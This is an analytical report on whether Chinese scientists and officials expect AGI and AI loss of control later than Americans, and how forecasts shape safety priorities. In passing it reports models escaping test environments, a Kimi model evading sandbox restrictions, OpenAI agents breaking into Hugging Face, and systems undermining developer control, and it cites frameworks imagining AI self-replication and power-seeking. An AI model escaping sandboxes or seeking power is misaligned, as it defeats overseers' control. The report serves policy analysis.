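Two incidents also provide some evidence on control. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models have contacted the company's servers without permission, though Colville reports follow-up research suggesting that this was probably an accident. Neither incident was the kind of loss of control that worries Yi Zeng or Huang Tiejun.

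### What scientists have said about losing control

Huang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has written about this danger for longer than most. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain. He was mostly hopeful about such a "superbrain" but admitted that it might be a devil rather than an angel. By 2021 he and six co-authors had described the security risks of AGI, including models that people cannot interpret and a machine "consciousness" that they cannot control.

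Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he was putting more weight on defence, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. He gave no sign of regretting his support for the pause.

Logogram notes that Huang's expected date for AGI has stayed close to 2045 since 2015. His opinions about risk changed a good deal over those years, so an earlier date for AGI cannot explain the change. How worried a Chinese scientist sounds may therefore not indicate when he expects AGI.

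Huang also distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He considers the flood of poor-quality text from language models a gradual danger. Gradual dangers have no obvious starting date, so his answer would be hard to record in a survey that asks when AI will become seriously dangerous.

Zhou says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety more recently. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. He has often complained that work on safety lags behind capability. The rule ties safety to what AI can do rather than to a forecast, which may be why Zhou can press for more safety research without naming a year.

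Zhang Bo has described loss of control both as a future danger and as something that has already happened. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control only of machines about as intelligent as themselves, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to make reliable, not that machines were seizing power. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", without saying when that might happen. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress present faults.

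Yi Zeng expects the worst danger to come last, from superintelligence. People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) carried an interview with him on 9 January, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted it in English a month later. In it, he calls AGI an information-processing tool but says superintelligence would be more like a living being, with thoughts that people might not understand. He thinks developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. He expects the real challenge "in the long run", because the present method of teaching models human values, by having people rate their answers, will probably fail with superintelligence. He would rather slow down than risk an irreversible mistake.

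In July 2023, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in the near term as well as the long term. He may have become less worried about the near term since then, but the 2026 interview is weak evidence of that because it was short and about superintelligence.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, is less inclined to slow AI development. The Russian news site sia.ru, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. People could lose control of such systems, so he does not dismiss the danger, but he could hold this position whether he expected them soon or decades from now.

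### Joint statements with foreign scientists

Chinese scientists have come closest to a common position on timing in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in 2023. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and others signed the statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, warning that AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within their lifetimes. They also proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

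In Venice in September 2024, the participants agreed that AI would likely surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and noted that many experts thought this was imminent. In Shanghai in July 2025, they pointed to existing systems that had shown some ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

"Within our lifetimes" is a loose limit that could mean fifty years for a young researcher but much less for Yao, who was 77 when he signed. People with very different forecasts could accept that wording, and the meetings attract scientists who already take the danger seriously. Even so, the Chinese signatories endorsed the same words about timing as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western scientists warning about AI, so there is no visible national difference, at least in this group.

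Politics also affects what Chinese scientists say in public. Logogram explains that they generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Many of the statements it collects were speeches in Chinese to audiences in China, so the speakers were probably not trying mainly to reassure foreigners. But Logogram deliberately chose scientists who talk about safety, and scientists who dismiss the subject have little reason to give speeches about it.

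### Loss of control in the governance frameworks

Official documents are weaker evidence of what researchers think, although experts often help to write them. In September 2024, an AI safety governance framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China included an explicit loss-of-control scenario for the first time. According to the framework, no one can rule out that future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

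The regulator published an expanded version of the framework in September 2025. It describes a scenario that begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, and it adds a principle of preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

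Neither version gives a date for the scenario. "Cannot be ruled out" is compatible with a 1% chance by 2035 or a 40% chance by 2080. But the sudden leap would leave people less time to react, so an official who took it seriously would want to prepare sooner, even with no idea of when it might happen.

In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside ordinary security problems such as tampered data, and require developers to be able to stop an agent that misbehaves. The danger here is that an agent does something improper this year. The Chinese word 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") covers both this and a machine takeover, as Zhang Bo's remarks also suggest. A reader of official papers could therefore conclude that China expects loss of control now, which would be right about misbehaving agents, or at some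 unknown time in the future, which would be right about a takeover.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen's essay of September 2026 is the strongest official evidence that Chinese priorities differ from those of American AI companies. It appeared after a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Chen did not mention extinction. His first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale psychological warfare could damage social stability, and his second was cyber threats, including the theft of sensitive and personal information. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) describes his message as a warning of an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

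Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a research institute linked to the intelligence services, gave a similar list in the Party newspaper *Study Times* on 26 November. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he named deepfakes, psychological manipulation and biased algorithms as dangers to public trust and to the state's decisions. He did not treat AI risk as remote. He thought technology was developing faster than the law and wanted a national network to watch for threats, including biological ones, in real time.

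Both men work in state security, so they would probably write about subversion and espionage whatever China's scientists believe. Their American counterparts are intelligence officials, but commentators contrasted Chen with Anthropic researchers. Differences between a Chinese minister and American laboratory staff reflect their jobs more than their countries.

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a much more alarming article. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs, who collected reactions to it, found several ways of reading the article:

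- Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet.
- Others may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The article does not call for AI development to slow down.
- Some Chinese readers understand the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI repeatedly improving itself.

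The general idea behind the warning had reached *Qiushi*'s readers four months before the November article, though in a less prestigious place, the journal's website. There, in July, Zhong Yan (2026) discussed in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

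Zhong did give numbers, but they all came from abroad. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people completely lose control of AI, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030. He balanced them with Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The commentary included nothing about what Chinese scientists expected.

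A month before Zhong's commentary, the same website carried a very different essay from a related Party journal. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness of its own. He attributed panic about machines replacing people to a poor understanding of the technology and warned that it could lead to strategic mistakes. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain safe and under human control, but Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) mentions no date or level of AI at which control might fail.

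The statements that followed the November article don't look like a change of policy either. Fu's list of dangers ten days later, as reported, did not include a threat to human survival. Around the same time, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, ridiculed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI and praised the Chinese debate for its calm.

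Sheehan could be right about the strength of the language even if policy has not changed. The article probably makes it safer for Chinese scientists to discuss human extinction in public, because a leading Party journal has now done so. If more of them raise it in 2027, that would not necessarily mean they expect the danger sooner, because some may only feel freer to say what they already thought.

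### Later dangers or different ones

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials put different dangers first. The evidence is weaker for researchers, because Zhang Bo's early concern was deepfakes, while Zeng and Huang are concerned about superintelligence. The government also treats unemployment as a current danger. According to Colville, on 24 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told provincial authorities to assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects likely to cause major employment shocks.

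There is much less evidence that Chinese researchers expect the same dangers later than Americans do. Testers in both countries were worried about biological weapons by mid-2025, and officials in Beijing regard AI-assisted cyberattacks as a current problem. A difference in timing is most plausible for loss of control. Zeng considers it a long-term danger, and if Huang thinks it requires AGI, he presumably expects it around 2045. But two scientists' views don't establish a national difference, especially since some American researchers also think the danger is distant.

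Two people can rank dangers differently and still expect them at the same time. Suppose an official in Beijing and a researcher in San Francisco both see a 5% chance that people lose control of an advanced AI by 2035, and a 90% chance that deepfakes cause a serious riot before then. The official writes about deepfakes because he is responsible for public order, while the researcher writes about loss of control because she thinks extinction would be far worse than any riot. Their readers will probably conclude that the Chinese expect loss of control later, although the two forecasts are identical.

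## Reasons offered for a difference

No survey has shown that researchers in China expect AGI later than American researchers do, but observers have suggested several reasons they might. Most of these concern what Chinese officials want, what companies can afford or what people feel free to say. Any of these could make Chinese AI look cautious from abroad without affecting when researchers expect AGI.

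### State priorities

China's main AI policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, medicine, education and government. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports that AI devices, agents and applications are meant to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 sets no date for AGI. In the official English wording, given in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. AI Safety in China finds that much of the plan's language on AI development repeats the AI+ policy almost word for word.

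Still, the planners probably did mean AGI. Qian observes that they list 通用人工智能 separately from 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), so the first term is unlikely to be just another name for versatile chatbots.

State priorities could delay AGI if they drew Chinese scientists away from research that would have led to it. But this would hardly change a worldwide forecast if American companies are likely to build AGI first. Priorities could also affect what scientists think about. A scientist who spends years on hospital software, among colleagues doing similar work, may seldom have a reason to consider when AGI will arrive. There is little direct evidence for either effect.

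The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. If the leadership listens to them, late expectations could be the cause of its focus on applications rather than the result.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want AI to strengthen many industries. They could have these priorities whether they expected AGI in 2030 or 2060.

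The emphasis on applications also does not stop researchers from working on AGI. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories have justified AGI research as a contribution to AI+. Scientists who care about AGI also have some access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. He thinks AGI must sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings as well as process data.

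### The debate over whether China is racing

The best-known argument about Chinese intentions is a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between an invented "believer" and an invented "sceptic" over whether China was racing to build AGI and whether its leaders were "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defined "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive work is likely within years rather than decades, which would justify heavy investment.

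| Subject | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Politburo called for AGI in 2023, and local governments announced AGI plans | A ministry's AGI projects planned computing centres with only 1,024 chips, and it grouped AGI with the metaverse |
| DeepSeek | Its founder met Xi Jinping and the premier | Hardware companies got the best seats, and policy still favoured applications |
| Money | The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | The money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks avoid risky bets |
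| Chips | Export controls prevent Chinese companies from building huge clusters | China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters |

The sceptic's point about chips is the most relevant to expected dates. The sceptic argues that if investors were convinced AGI was close, someone would have gathered the scattered chips into a few large clusters. This is a reasonable inference about investors, though the chips have many owners and might be hard to gather for other reasons. It is little evidence of what researchers expect, because they do not decide where the chips go.

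ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. It also criticised its own question for treating China as a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results and investors are unsure.

The verdict is better evidence about whether a country is racing to build AGI than about when its researchers expect AGI. To race, a country has to want AGI, think it possible soon, and be able to pay for the attempt. A Chinese founder might expect AGI in 2029 and still not race because he can't get enough chips.

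ChinaTalk also said its conclusion might change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and talked differently about AGI. The talk has changed since then, as the line in the Five-Year Plan and the warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion show. Companies have become more explicit too. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is still devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier.

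There is less sign of centralised resources. Chan compares China's domestic chip programme to the Manhattan Project, but chips have many uses besides AGI. Zhipu's new spending on self-training AI comes from only one company. The sceptic's case therefore still looks fairly strong for the government, which Qian calls "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but much weaker for the leading AI companies.

### Chips and money

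American companies are spending far more on AI. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan said Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. After the four companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

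Alibaba plans to spend an average of a little under $18 billion a year. The four American companies plan to spend an average of about $181 billion each in 2026, roughly ten times as much. This compares one Chinese company with the four biggest American spenders, so it does not measure the gap between the countries.

China is replacing some of the chips it cannot buy. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects many of them into larger systems.

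Having fewer chips could lead Chinese researchers to make later forecasts. Chan argues in his September article that Chinese companies think AI is a long way from rapid self-improvement because they have less computing power and their own progress is slower. Qian told Mint that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their systems are more advanced.

But the effect on dates may be small. In April, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones. A researcher who judged progress only by models eight months behind the frontier might expect AGI eight months too late, but some of the forecasts in the surveys are decades apart.

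Slower progress in China could matter more than a fixed lag. An engineer in Shenzhen might think that AGI is four years away at the American pace and that Chinese companies progress half as fast. She would then expect an American AGI in four years and a Chinese one in eight. She would give the later date only if she were asked about China or assumed that she was.

Qian suggests that China's shortage of computing power is a serious handicap if automated programming is the main route to AGI. In her view, this gives Chinese companies an incentive to prefer theories in which robots and data from the physical world matter more, and in which AGI takes long enough for Chinese chips to improve. She thinks the shortage, government policy and sincere belief probably reinforced each other, and she doesn't accuse the companies of inventing these views for convenience.

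The shortage of advanced AI chips may have made Zhang Bo's idea of embodied AI more popular, but it cannot have been the source of the idea. He was already a pioneer of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the United States restricted exports of those chips in October 2022.

The suggestion also implies that the companies with the fewest chips should be the keenest on robots. Chan says the shortage affects start-ups most. Yet among the start-ups, DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots and Zhipu treats programming agents as central, while the head of Alibaba, which has far more money, stresses feedback from the physical world. Three companies are too few for a proper test, but the pattern is closer to the opposite of what the suggestion implies.

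A company that is short of chips can also decide that AGI needs fewer of them, as Liang appears to have done. In *Topology of "China AI"*, afraw interviews H, an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, who says Liang is certain that AGI has to be "sparse", meaning that it uses little of its capacity at any moment, much as the human brain does. DeepSeek's models already work partly this way, activating only some of their parameters for each piece of text. If Liang is right, AGI might need less computing power than American companies think, and so arrive sooner.

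A shortage of chips thus gives people a motive to play down the importance of computing power, which is different from a motive to expect slow progress. Qian applies the same reasoning to the United States, where companies with plenty of chips have an incentive to believe that software and computing power will decide everything. Whatever people in China believe, that incentive could help explain why American executives give early dates for artificial general intelligence.

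### Community and the "faith gap"

People who worry about advanced AI can make a well-paid career of it in San Francisco, Washington or London, but in China it is more of a hobby, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, because there are very few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral study. Chinese law makes it hard for private donors to support independent organisations, because charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. None of China's 539 billionaires has built a large AI safety fund like those in the West.

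Researchers' jobs probably affect which forecasts people hear. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to take a job preparing for it in 2028, so people who take such jobs tend to expect it early. They also publish their forecasts and discuss them with colleagues who hold similar views. A graduate in Beijing might be just as convinced that AGI is near but work on advertising software and never publish a forecast. American forecasts would then look earlier even if researchers in both countries had the same range of opinions.

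In his interview with afraw, H also described a difference in belief. The interviewer suggested that few people in China genuinely believe in AGI, meaning superintelligence, and that founders often mention it for prestige or government subsidies. H agreed completely. He said that intellectual life in China does not encourage "technological faith", and he could name perhaps only Liang as truly committed to AGI in the industry. He thought that Chinese engineers concentrate on getting things done and seldom ask what the technology fundamentally is, while Silicon Valley has the opposite problem of too many "philosopher kings".

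H has spent a decade at large Chinese technology companies, so his impression deserves some weight. But in the 2025 interview he was agreeing with the interviewer's suggestion, and he gave no dates. Chorzempa's later assessment of the companies is quite different. A lack of faith in superintelligence also doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI late. An engineer could regard AI as just a tool and still expect it to do nearly all office work by 2032.

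Distance from California cannot fully explain the difference either. H reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong, a US-based forum where people discuss AI forecasts and risks, so he could follow the same arguments as an engineer at Anthropic. He prefers those sites to Chinese ones partly because people there will contradict even famous researchers.

American companies may be the unusual ones. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, told Thompson that AGI has always been the "anchor" for how Americans see AI, so they treat every safety incident or solved maths problem as a clue to whether it is close. He thinks China's political leaders look at such events without having AGI in mind. American Affairs also describes the American view of AI competition as a sprint to AGI. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, offers what he calls a "hot take" that the people building AI in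 the West are trying to create the futures they read about in science fiction as children.

Some evidence suggests that American companies are the outlier. The European researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also described scepticism in their countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute's mostly North American panel gave much later dates than American company heads. Almost any group will seem to expect AGI late when compared with the staff of a few Californian companies, though those companies may still be right.

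### Limits on public speech

Chinese researchers and their employers cannot say everything they think. H says DeepSeek needs approval for its public communications from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Party committee. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, sees more similarities than differences between China and the United States on AI safety, but says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that such issues "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China".

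Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that writers in China are more worried about politics than about early dates. They would presumably avoid early dates if these limits explained the lack of early Chinese forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, describes AI automating its own research by 2027 while American and Chinese companies race each other. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model and Chinese AI systems betray the Communist Party.

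The day after the scenario's release, two mainstream Chinese news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, were carrying an article with a detailed timetable from it. The article left out everything about China but kept the predictions that AI would reach AGI in July 2027 and that by December people might have only months left to control their future.

Other Chinese versions from the first few days followed a similar pattern:

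- A video with Chinese subtitles used 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the authors. It kept the discussion of forecasts and an intelligence explosion but left out the sections on China and on AI with the wrong goals.
- A blogger discussed the rivalry between the two countries in detail but called China "East Big" (东大), a mild disguise.
- Another writer covered the sensitive parts, including Taiwan, by presenting the scenario as science fiction.

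Outsiders don't know who made the cuts. The writers may have censored themselves, or editors or officials may have told them what to leave out. The original website remained accessible in China. Most of the Chinese versions had small audiences, so the authorities may not have cared about them. The nine articles, videos and discussions, all from one week, show that Chinese media could publish a very early date for AGI, but not how the rules work in general.

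*AI 2027* also drew open disagreement on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a discussion of it had about 155,000 views. Some contributors dismissed the scenario as semi-science fiction or suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy, while one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. Many objected to how it portrayed China.

These reactions point to distrust of the forecasters as another reason for scepticism. Americans who predict AGI soon often call for restrictions on China's access to chips. When American company heads called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. A Chinese reader who sees the forecasts as part of a campaign against China may reject the early dates along with the policies proposed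 with them. This distrust would affect what people believe as well as what they say.

Limits on speech make silence hard to interpret. A count of public forecasts would miss a Chinese scientist who expects AGI in 2030 but whose employer won't let her say so. It would also miss a colleague who expects AGI in 2080 and has never thought the subject worth an article. Anonymous surveys avoid much of this problem. In the anonymous 2021 survey inside China, the most common date given for strong AI was 2050. That result does not suggest a widespread hidden belief that AGI was imminent, though respondents may well have changed their minds since ChatGPT appeared.

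### Culture and optimism

Some writers trace the difference to culture. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts apocalyptic Western ideas about AI with a Chinese tendency to see it as part of nature. It also suggests that people in Beijing trust the state to stay in control. If an AI went rogue, officials could switch it off, shut down the internet and detain those responsible.

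In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) argues that China has long treated science as a main means of developing the country and building the state. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, tells Gulf News that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation.

These accounts may explain why warnings of extinction sound foreign to many people in China, but they are much less useful for explaining when people expect AGI. Opinions about AGI have changed much faster than culture does. Allen Zhu, a Chinese investor, called believers in AGI delusional, but a year later he almost believed in it himself. Field and colleagues' participants also reported scepticism in Germany and Britain, even though both countries share much of the Western tradition of stories about the end of the world.

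Optimism about technology is an even worse explanation for late dates. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm could expect it to match people in 2030 or in 2090. If optimism affects dates at all, it should probably make them earlier, since people who think engineers usually succeed will expect them to succeed at building AGI too. In the 2023 conference survey, respondents educated in Asia gave both earlier dates and a higher chance of an extremely good outcome.

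Trust in the state could change how much danger a researcher expects from AGI without changing when they expect it to arrive. Suppose two researchers both see a 25% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045, and assume for simplicity that any loss of control would follow as soon as AGI arrives. One researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that people would lose control of AGI. The other trusts the authorities and puts the chance at one in twenty.

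| | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI, both researchers | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of losing control, one case in five | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of losing control, one case in twenty | 1.25% | 2.5% |

If a survey asks when the chance of losing control will reach 2.5%, the second researcher will say 2045. The first will name a year before 2035, because he thinks the chance will already be 5% by then. Their answers are more than ten years apart, although they agree completely about AGI. So trust that AI can be controlled might make Chinese researchers seem to expect loss of control later, and this is the most plausible way culture could affect the answers.

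### Whether the causes fit the conference surveys

A good explanation of why Chinese researchers give late dates should also fit the conference surveys, where respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America. Many of the respondents educated in Asia worked elsewhere, so it helps to ask how each cause would affect someone who studied in China and then moved to California.

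| Cause | Effect after moving to California | Could it explain earlier dates? |
|---|---|---|
| State priorities | Mostly disappears | No |
| Shortage of chips and money | Mostly disappears | No |
| Community | American colleagues replace Chinese ones | Only in part |
| Limits on speech | Much weaker | No |
| Culture | Probably lasts | Yes, but only if it makes dates earlier |

State priorities, the chip shortage and limits on speech could all lead researchers in China to give later dates, while having little effect on those who leave. The surveys are consistent with this. But without these pressures, researchers who had left should have given about the same dates as their American-educated colleagues, and they gave earlier ones. The large gap in the 2016 survey also came before the AI+ policy and the American export controls of 2022, so neither can have caused it.

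The community explanation is slightly stronger. Researchers at American universities may learn early in their careers that predicting AGI makes them look foolish, and people who took their first degree in Asia may have absorbed less of that attitude. This would explain why researchers educated in North America gave such late dates. But it is speculative, and it assumes that American universities are unusually sceptical. The usual version of the community explanation assumes instead that people in San Francisco are unusually credulous. Both assumptions could be true, because they concern different groups of Americans.

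Chinese culture is also a poor explanation for later dates. People presumably keep at least some influence from their upbringing, so if the culture made researchers expect AGI late, respondents educated in China should have given later dates than the Americans. In 2016 they gave much earlier ones. Optimism about technology could explain that result, but it would also predict early dates among researchers in China.

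None of the five causes alone can explain why researchers in China expect AGI late while people who studied there expect it early. Taking migration into account could explain both, if the researchers most excited about AGI are also the most likely to leave China, but nobody appears to have tested this.

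## How expected dates bear on safety priorities

Even if Chinese researchers expect AGI later than American researchers do, they will not necessarily work less on extreme dangers such as loss of control and more on present harms such as fraud. A later date can make long-term safety research more worthwhile, and governments and companies often choose their priorities for reasons that have little to do with dates.

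### From dates to priorities

The argument depends on four premises:

1. Researchers in one country expect extreme dangers later than researchers in the other.
2. The later a danger is likely to come, the less worthwhile it is to prepare for it now.
3. The people who decide on safety work share the researchers' forecasts and act on them.
4. Money and attention are limited, so whatever they do not spend on extreme dangers goes to present harms.

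The evidence that Chinese and American researchers expect different dates is weak, especially for extreme dangers. The rest of the argument is worth testing separately because people often take it for granted.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his safety priorities on when he expects AI advances. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the law to require tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

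Anthropic's proposals that month also included wage insurance and a bigger social safety net. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly has reason to worry sooner about both jobs and loss of control, so an early expected date can increase work on both. Some measures also serve both purposes. For example, a reliable way to stop a misbehaving AI agent would help a bank this year and might help everyone later.

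Few decision-makers follow researchers' forecasts as closely as Amodei follows his own. Officials' duties can determine their priorities regardless of when scientists expect AGI. A start-up with little money may do no long-term safety research even if its founder expects AGI in 2029.

### An eight-year programme

An invented example can test the premise about later dangers. Suppose a safety programme would take eight years to produce a reliable way of keeping people in control of advanced AI, and would be useless if the danger arrived before then. An early forecaster gives a 60% chance that the danger will arrive within eight years, and a late forecaster gives 15%. For simplicity, the example holds each forecaster's yearly risk constant, at about 11% for the early forecaster and 2% for the late one.

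| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger arrives within 8 years | 60% | 15% |
| Chance that the programme finishes in time if it starts now | 40% | 85% |
| Chance that it finishes in time if it starts in 5 years | 23% | 77% |
| Chance lost by waiting | 17 points | 8 points |

Someone who expects AGI later should value the programme more than twice as highly as someone who expects it sooner, because they think it is much more likely to finish in time. Expecting AGI later therefore strengthens the case for slow research rather than weakening it.

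Researchers who expect the danger sooner have more reason to choose quick projects. Suppose a two-year project is worth 100 if it finishes before the danger arrives, and an eight-year programme is worth 150 if it does. Allowing for the chance that the danger comes first, a researcher who expects it early might value the short project at 80 and the long programme at 60. One who expects it later might value them at 96 and about 128. The first researcher should then choose the short project and the second the long programme, although both care about the same danger.

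Even on the late forecaster's dates, starting the programme five years late creates an 8% chance that the danger arrives before the work is done but after an immediate start would have finished it. If the danger is human extinction, that is a strong reason to start now. But researchers who waited would know more about the systems they were trying to control. If that knowledge cut the programme from eight years to three, the late start would finish at the same time as an immediate one.

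The example assumes that the danger will come eventually. Someone who sees an even chance that it never comes should value the programme half as much, but because they doubt that the danger is real, not because they expect it later. How far ahead people plan also matters, since an official whose superiors judge him on the next five years gains nothing from an eight-year programme, whichever forecaster is right.

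### What developers have done

If expecting artificial general intelligence sooner leads to more work on extreme dangers, American companies should do more of this work than Chinese ones, and in some respects they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets capability levels at which stricter safeguards apply. The Chinese framework with the yellow and red lines came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, not from a company that sells models.

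Chinese and American researchers differ less in which dangers they test for. By July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory had tested models for all four dangers on Amodei's list, nearly a year before he asked for a law on them. Whatever dates its staff expected, they considered these dangers close enough to measure.

The response to a worrying result may matter more. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it had doubts about the model and biological weapons. The Shanghai testers also had doubts about most models, but an institute's finding does not oblige a company to change its product.

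Chinese companies have taken some precautions. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data from a model, and Zhipu had people review every risky change that its programming agent proposed. Removing data suits companies that let anyone download their models, as many Chinese companies do, because once people have their own copies, the only safeguards left are those inside the model. An American company that runs a model on its own servers can also block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. Removing the data was evidently not enough for Moonshot, since its model still did well on a cyber benchmark.

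The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They think the Americans are working on the hard problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security, and that Chinese labs can use the results. This explanation for a difference in safety effort does not depend on expected dates.

A Chinese company could adopt this plan even if it expected AGI in three years. If it is eight months behind American companies, it can expect most new dangers to appear first in an American model. But the plan works only if American companies solve the problems and publish the solutions, and only while the Chinese company remains behind them.

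Expecting AGI soon has not guaranteed careful practice in the United States either. OpenAI expects rapid progress, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. These examples are too few, and the companies too different in size, to show how much of the contrast between the two countries comes from expected dates.

### Early dates and haste, late dates and caution

People can also use an early date as a reason to hurry. According to the blog Noahpinion, leading AI developers feel trapped in a race because someone else will build the technology if they stop, so each tries to make sure the most powerful AI is its own, which it considers the safest. The race becomes more urgent the sooner they expect superintelligence.

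Some American officials apply the same reasoning to countries. Matt Sheehan, a Chinese AI policy specialist, tells Thompson that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if America lost to China in AI. The fear is that a country with superintelligence could disable its rival's computer systems and nuclear weapons. Sheehan doubts that passing some threshold would give China such a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. Anyone who accepts it and expects superintelligence soon has a reason to spend less time on safety.

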